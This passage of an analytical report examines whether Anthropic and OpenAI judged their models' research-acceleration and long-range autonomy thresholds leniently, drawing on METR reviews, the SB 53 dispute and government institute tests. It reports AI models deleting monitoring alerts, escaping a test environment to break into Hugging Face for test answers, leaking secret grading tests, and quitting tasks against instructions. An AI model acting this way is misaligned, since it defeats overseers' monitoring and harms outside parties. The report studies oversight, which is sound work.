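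Benchmark scores for unreleased models were especially useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that they rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and that its rate otherwise did not change. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this. METR also knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

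Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. It let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's conclusion. More openness might not have settled the matter, because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

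### Why the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since, then repeated the comparison under different assumptions.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
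| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score (95% confidence interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval leaves out some important uncertainties, such as which models belong in the comparison. The wider range shows how much depends on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. An index like AECI has no natural unit. When a new model solves a few tasks that older ones could not, the improvement is large if those tasks are much harder than the rest and small if they are only slightly harder. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so it is impossible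 to tell from the benchmarks alone whether progress has barely accelerated or almost tripled. It is also getting harder to tell because models now solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

The drop to 1.4 is the result that fits least well with the view that Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the other developers' models would misrepresent Anthropic's progress.

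The main estimate of 1.9 uses METR's measure of the average rate over about nineteen months as its baseline, but Anthropic's policy requires the fastest sustained rate. METR noted that those months may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If, for example, scores rose by 12 points a year on average but by 14 during the best sustained stretch, progress at 1.9 times the average would be 22.8 points a year, only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate. But if AI was already helping a good deal before October 2025, METR's baseline is too fast, and the factor under Anthropic's policy would be higher than 1.9.

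Anthropic's policy refers to capabilities overall, while the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR limited its conclusion to these "well-specified" tasks and was unsure how far the gains extended to other work. Not everyone on its team accepted the central estimate of about two. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump, and METR also had the evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make in public.

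Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku, a smaller model. METR reached 1.9 by adding more of the recent internal models. Both of Anthropic's figures are lower than the 1.97 that METR had calculated from the private August report. They don't necessarily contradict it, since the 1.5 is only a lower limit and the figures may rest on different models or indicators. But the public figures in September made Anthropic seem further from its threshold than the private report had in August.

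### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

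The threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a doubling in progress, and it would be one even if METR's estimate were well off. It is harder to tell whether progress has doubled at all.

The 80% figure also shows how Anthropic could have answered a slightly different question in its public report. Suppose progress is 2.1 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.9 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 1.1). Anthropic could truthfully write that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. But it would still have crossed the threshold as worded in its policy, because total progress had more than doubled and AI was the main cause.

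METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, Lorica writes.

To assess whether AI could double the rate of progress while people still direct the work, Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power only triples, as in a baseline year, the gain from each unit of computing power must be 27-fold, or three baseline years' worth of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra also concludes that improvement per unit would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

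Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so quadrupling labour without adding computing power only doubles progress. Making this part of progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is an uplift of about ten.

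In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because staff voted with emoji and METR had earlier found that people judge their own productivity gains badly. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence. The change is still large compared with February, when the median respondent in Anthropic's survey reported getting twice as much work done. In Cotra's model, an uplift of two would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in the early months of the acceleration.

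### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) noted the filing on 27 October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. On 6 November, Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement in it that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

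This warning is much clearer than the one in August, which the setting may partly explain. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are safe enough, but in a stock-market filing it has a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over omitted risks. Even so, Anthropic still described the crossing as something that might happen soon, while METR thought it might already have happened in July.

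Cotra went further than METR. She thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on METR's public assessment and Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR, but she was writing in a personal capacity, had not worked on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion was about November, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. It also depends on using METR's central estimate of about two as the relevant factor. A reader who gave more weight to the 1.4 estimate, or who thought Anthropic had once progressed faster than METR's baseline suggests, could reasonably disagree.

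Mowshowitz found the acceleration unsurprising, though some other outsiders had expected much less. He thanked Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wished it had redacted less.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when reporters asked about the findings (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, then wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was difficult to measure precisely. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. As Brinsa relates the post, McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, so the statement in the S-1 remained the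 company's clearest position in early November.

### Rounding down near the threshold

The strongest evidence of leniency is that Anthropic left the sentence saying progress had plausibly doubled out of the public report in August. It is hard to see how that information would help competitors make faster progress. Anthropic later let METR publish both the sentence and the 1.97 figure, although it could have redacted them, so it can hardly have considered them too sensitive to reveal. Leaving the sentence out made a close call look like a clear one in the company's favour.

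Anthropic also had reasons to prefer the conclusion that it had not yet crossed the threshold. The opposite conclusion could have made an outside review compulsory, and the company was preparing to sell shares at a time of public concern about AI that improves itself. Neither fact shows that these interests influenced the wording.

But Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding how close it was. METR began work there at its invitation two days before the August report came out, so the company faced an outside review even though its own answer was "not yet." Anthropic gave METR the data behind the 1.97 and its private admission that it might have crossed the threshold. Even in its public sentence, Anthropic told readers which number mattered and that it had not ruled out reaching it soon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new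 and sometimes alarming information.

The verdict may also have been right. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, and some of METR's later analyses gave factors far below two. METR's review shows that Anthropic stated its conclusion more firmly in public than it held it in private, but does not show that Anthropic misread its evidence.

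The bar for announcing "not yet" should be strict when a threshold is meant as an early warning. A false alarm about acceleration would have brought Anthropic some unwelcome attention and perhaps a review that METR was already carrying out, while a missed warning could leave everyone less time to prepare for much more capable models. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should have announced "not yet" only if it thought the chance of a crossing was below 20%. A chance that low is hard to reconcile with a central estimate just under two and a private note that a crossing was plausible.

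## Did OpenAI underrate its models' long-range autonomy?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it thought might be dangerous in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI disagreed because it had seen no evidence that the model could carry out long plans without human direction, but it admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. The evidence it published neither showed that the model had this ability nor ruled it out. Five months later, newer OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. This is much stronger evidence of autonomy, but it comes from different models.

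### The accusation under SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said the High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

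Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company said it needed the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

OpenAI was therefore making one claim about what a clause meant and another about what its model could do. Only the second bears on whether OpenAI read autonomy evidence leniently, but the meaning of the clause determines how much evidence OpenAI needed.

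### What the clause required

The clause is in a table in OpenAI's framework. The table has separate columns for the level of ability, the harm it could lead to, and the safeguards OpenAI must have. Autonomy appears in the harm column but not in the safeguards column.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, April 2025, on harm | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get round sandboxing or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" |
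| Framework, April 2025, on safeguards | For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must have safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" |
| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

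The safeguards column supports Calvin's view. There, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only for "external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". It could have added a condition about autonomy if it had wanted one.

An appendix to the framework also counts against OpenAI's interpretation. It lists claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company would support with tests of long-range autonomy. If only models with long-range autonomy needed these safeguards, OpenAI could never truthfully make that claim about a model that needed them.

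OpenAI's interpretation has some support too. Under the framework, OpenAI should identify how a harm could plausibly occur and then choose safeguards that would prevent it. The harm here is a model escaping the controls OpenAI uses to manage every other risk, and the framework describes this harm only for models with long-range autonomy. The safeguards would therefore prevent little harm if a model lacked that autonomy.

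The critics' interpretation is more natural, because someone who wants to know what a High rating requires will look in the column of requirements. The timing also looks bad for OpenAI, which explained its intended meaning only in the document that announced the High rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

In practice, the two interpretations differ mainly in the burden of proof. Under the critics' interpretation, OpenAI could go ahead without new safeguards only if it showed that the model lacked autonomy, whereas under OpenAI's, it needed the safeguards only if there was evidence that the model had autonomy. With so little evidence either way, the choice of interpretation could determine whether the safeguards were required.

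### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding. The model must be able to sustain something like a serious cyberattack without human direction, and to trick people if the attack requires it. The definition does not specify a length of time or a test score.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not yet have evidence" of this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. The card did not include a TerminalBench score or state what score would have worried OpenAI. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result of the proxy tests.

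A proxy like TerminalBench is most useful when the model does badly. A model that fails at fairly short computer tasks will not manage an attack that lasts for days, but a model that succeeds at them might or might not. Without the score, outsiders cannot tell whether the result was reassuring.

The cybersecurity tests in the same card are more informative. In simulated networks where the model had to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI concluded that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". In one exercise the model set off alerts, found an unintended way into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This is a small example of the harm that the disputed safeguards are supposed to prevent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested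 the model and found it still making meaningful progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

Other results in the card suggest much less autonomy. OpenAI counted a scenario as a success if the model managed it at least once in 16 attempts, so the 80% shows what the model could sometimes do but not how reliably. The simulated networks also lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target, and the model failed the hardest scenarios about evading detection.

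Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model a different set of scenarios with several stages and realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. In other tests, Irregular had to restart the model when it stopped early, often because it had asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. A model that has to be told to continue is not fully autonomous, although a simple program could do this.

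Apollo Research tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when told to. It scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human experts. The tasks were short, so the result is not direct evidence of long-range autonomy. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested largely on that.

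The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A model can outperform its competitors on a benchmark and still be far from able to carry out a long attack. But the Midas Project was arguing that OpenAI could not prove the newer model lacked autonomy, so it did not need to prove that the model had it.

### Different standards for cybersecurity and autonomy

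OpenAI was much stricter about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had put the probability of each at 30%, the model would have received extra safeguards for its cyber abilities but none for its autonomy.

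The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Such an attack is close to OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy. The abilities differ, since a long attack may require persistence or deception that a short one does not. But OpenAI had no good test of the difference, so it had little basis for being more confident about autonomy than about cybersecurity.

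OpenAI later wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, that it had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This general practice would have led to a more cautious answer about long-range autonomy, but it did not automatically apply because OpenAI had never set a threshold for that capability.

A more cautious answer would also have required OpenAI to show that it had adequate safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for that purpose, because it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. The monitoring did suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave, which was a reason to think the immediate danger was small, but not evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

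This was a lenient reading by the standard OpenAI used for cybersecurity, but it is weaker evidence that developers read such results more leniently than outsiders do. The Midas Project had only public documents, and it did not give its own estimate of the model's autonomy. An outside evaluator with access to the proxy results and the experts' reasoning might have agreed with OpenAI that the model probably fell short of long-range autonomy.

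### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents working together.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

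Johnston's inference about the July models is strong. OpenAI's definition gives a cyberattack as its example, and these models carried one out. People had given them the test, but the models chose to get the answers by attacking another company and worked out how to do it.

If hundreds of agents took part, the attack may not show that any one of them could have kept going for two and a half days. That matters for measuring a single agent's ability, but much less for safety, because an attack by a group is no less dangerous. California also alleges that OpenAI removes some safeguards from models during testing. This could help explain why the models attempted the attack, but not how they completed it.

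The incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong in February, because both models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's models could have gained long-range autonomy in the five months between. The best check would be to test GPT-5.3-Codex in the same environment, with the same number of agents and vulnerabilities. If it also escaped and carried out a long attack, OpenAI's proxies had missed something important. If it failed over many attempts, OpenAI's February judgment would look much better.

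OpenAI can no longer rely on its interpretation of the clause for its newer models. It was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so if the model also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed safeguards against misalignment for any large-scale internal deployment, even under that interpretation. It could still argue that a test is not a deployment, or that its safeguards were adequate.

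Some experts went further and told Nolan that the models might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer questions about this, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

### What OpenAI said later

OpenAI discussed another long-running model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), published the same week that it disclosed the incident. It explained that persistence gives such models more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. Limited use inside the company had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to develop new tests.

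This confirms that OpenAI's tests could miss problems that appear only when a model works for a long time. It does not show that OpenAI had underestimated how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work, since a test can measure a model's ability correctly and still fail to predict its behavior.

OpenAI's legal commitments had also changed by then. It had designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, however, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has three tiers for the risk of people losing control of a model, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

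These tiers depend on both a model's autonomy and its ability to escape notice. To reach the middle tier, a model must be able to do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model that could work alone for weeks but was easy to catch would not qualify, so OpenAI could have strong evidence of a model's autonomy and still place it in the lowest tier.

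### California's investigation and lawsuit

When Nolan asked about the Midas Project's accusation in February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. States responded much more strongly to the break-in. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

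California opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The lawsuit does not settle the February dispute. The title page of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count shows that the problem was frequent, but it does not measure how long the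 agents acted alone or how much they could do.

In its opening argument, the state mostly argues that OpenAI was reckless. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. If that is true, OpenAI understood what its models could do and failed to contain them, rather than underrating them. But the state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. That would be evidence of a lenient reading if OpenAI saw the signs and dismissed them, but of poor monitoring if nobody at the company noticed them.

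## How often do outside testers and government institutes agree with developers?

METR reached the same overall verdict as the developer in nine of the ten cases compared below. The disputes over Anthropic's acceleration threshold and OpenAI's long-range autonomy are a poor guide to how often disagreement occurs, because they became well known only because people disagreed. But METR's agreement is only modest evidence that developers read their evidence fairly, since METR often used a different standard from the developer's and it depended on information the developer supplied.

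### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that the model was below its High level for self-improvement. METR had tested the model before release and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a danger through AI taking over AI research or through "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the money and computers they need to run and keep running despite attempts to shut them down.

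A low score would be misleading if the model had deliberately done badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this by using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about GPT-5's training and what the company knew of its abilities.

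In November 2025, OpenAI also placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, as GPT-5 had.

METR projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead to check whether OpenAI's next models would also be safe. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days before the release. It took a figure near the top of the range for each date. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to a ceiling of 20 hours. It thought even models with a 20-hour horizon would be too unreliable to cause a catastrophe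 in either of the two ways it was considering, and concluded that the risk was low unless progress broke from the trend.

An outside evaluator can evidently underestimate the pace of progress too. By February 2026, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 14.5 hours, already above the worst case it had projected for April. This does not prove the projection wrong, because it was for OpenAI's models and METR had since enlarged its set of tasks. The estimate was also still below the 20-hour ceiling, though METR had little room for error.

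OpenAI and METR also used different thresholds. OpenAI asked whether a model's effect was like giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR asked whether AI could make researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise cause an explosion in AI abilities. A model that made researchers three times faster might well reach OpenAI's High level, but METR would still have called it low-risk. METR's verdict therefore does not confirm that either model was below High.

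It does support the view that they were far below Critical. Ajeya Cotra later estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times faster to double the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires a fivefold increase in that pace. By that estimate, a model that could not make researchers ten times faster would be far from passing the test.

METR had two weeks for the evaluation. It first got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without checking them. For example, OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.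 If OpenAI had been wrong about either, METR would probably have made the same mistake.

### Why one model had a time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

Models sometimes cheat on METR's tests by exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. When METR instead counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from dangerous.

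Seven months later, in June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about METR's secret grading tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

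| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because the treatment of cheating changes where a model's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people about 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above 20 hours. If the tester discards the four attempts, the model succeeded in three of the remaining six, or 50%, so its horizon is about 20 hours.

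The effect is largest on the longest tasks, and METR had few of those. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but these were still only 31 of 228. If a model appears to solve most of them, the fitted curve stays above 50% across the whole range of tasks, so the horizon has to be extrapolated. Leaving out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated did not solve this, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

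Scoring cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task but found a shortcut first, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Rerunning the tasks with the shortcuts removed would give a better measurement. METR used its standard method for its main estimate but did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

Instead, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI evidently agreed, since it released the model rather than halting development.

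This is one of the few times METR has judged whether a model reached a threshold in a developer's own framework, so it is a better comparison than the two GPT-5 cases. But METR's own test was inconclusive, and some of the evidence it used instead came from the company under review. METR also did not decide whether the model had reached High, which was less clear-cut.

The following month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which was the kind of cheating METR had reported, but on a much larger scale. The break-in does not contradict METR's verdict, because a model can be very good at breaking into computer systems without being able to automate research.

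METR has since developed harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so evaluators may increasingly have to rely on evidence from inside the companies.

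### Short tests of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, was still well below the company's engineers at AI research. METR (2026) had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set that limit, and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before.

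METR did see weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and in an open-ended research project it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

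Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion, which was fair, but METR sounded less sure. "Likely unable" might satisfy a reader who would accept a 50% chance that the judgment is wrong, but not one who would accept only 5%.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days. The developer's benchmark scores are useful because no outsider could run so many tests in two weeks, but an evaluator who starts from the same scores as the developer is not making an independent measurement.

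METR (2026) also had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research staff, and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that findings from outside testing were consistent with this. But METR had said that it did not design its work to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold, so the tests could be consistent with Anthropic's conclusion without giving it much support.

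METR needed eleven weeks and internal data to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October. This later estimate does not show that the September verdict was wrong. Anthropic's acceleration test concerns how fast the whole company is improving its models, which an evaluator with ten days of access to a model could hardly have estimated.

METR gave its readers a similar warning about Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with verifiable answers. These observations dated from 23 September but were not published until 9 November. By then METR had published its larger investigation, and it referred readers to that for its broader understanding of automation at Anthropic.

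### Reviews of Anthropic's misalignment reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. These reviews relate to autonomy only indirectly, because a model may be safe either because it has no harmful aims or because it is not capable enough to act on them, and only the second reason depends on evidence about its autonomy.

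In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the company's claims about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had access to both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

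Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same rating in early 2026. METR agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and again agreed with the conclusion, but it did not accept Anthropic's case for it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. METR had twice agreed with Anthropic earlier, but about older models, so its agreement does not show whether the new rating was high enough.

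### Government institutes measure but do not rule

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test one part of autonomy, which is whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. The model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy the files that make up the trained model out of a company's systems, and install them on other computers.

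The institute tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could set up copies on rented cloud computers and steal model files with only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build a system that would keep running. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute warned that the remaining weaknesses might soon disappear.

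METR reached a similar view of rogue replication when it evaluated GPT-5 four months later. But the institute had judged only models' ability to replicate themselves, and did not say whether any model had crossed a company's threshold. A model that can't replicate itself could still be very useful for AI research, so RepliBench provides little evidence about whether models have reached the thresholds for research automation.

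In 2026 the institutes also contributed to developers' system cards, often on subjects other than autonomy. For example, Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the UK institute tested the model on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. This result bears more directly on autonomy, and a stricter reader than OpenAI could have cited it as a reason not to rule out long-range autonomy.

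None of the institutes in these cases judged whether a model had reached a developer's autonomy threshold. Their findings are sometimes among the best measurements available, but they cannot count as agreement or disagreement with a developer's conclusion that its model is below the threshold.

### Verdicts that few outsiders have checked

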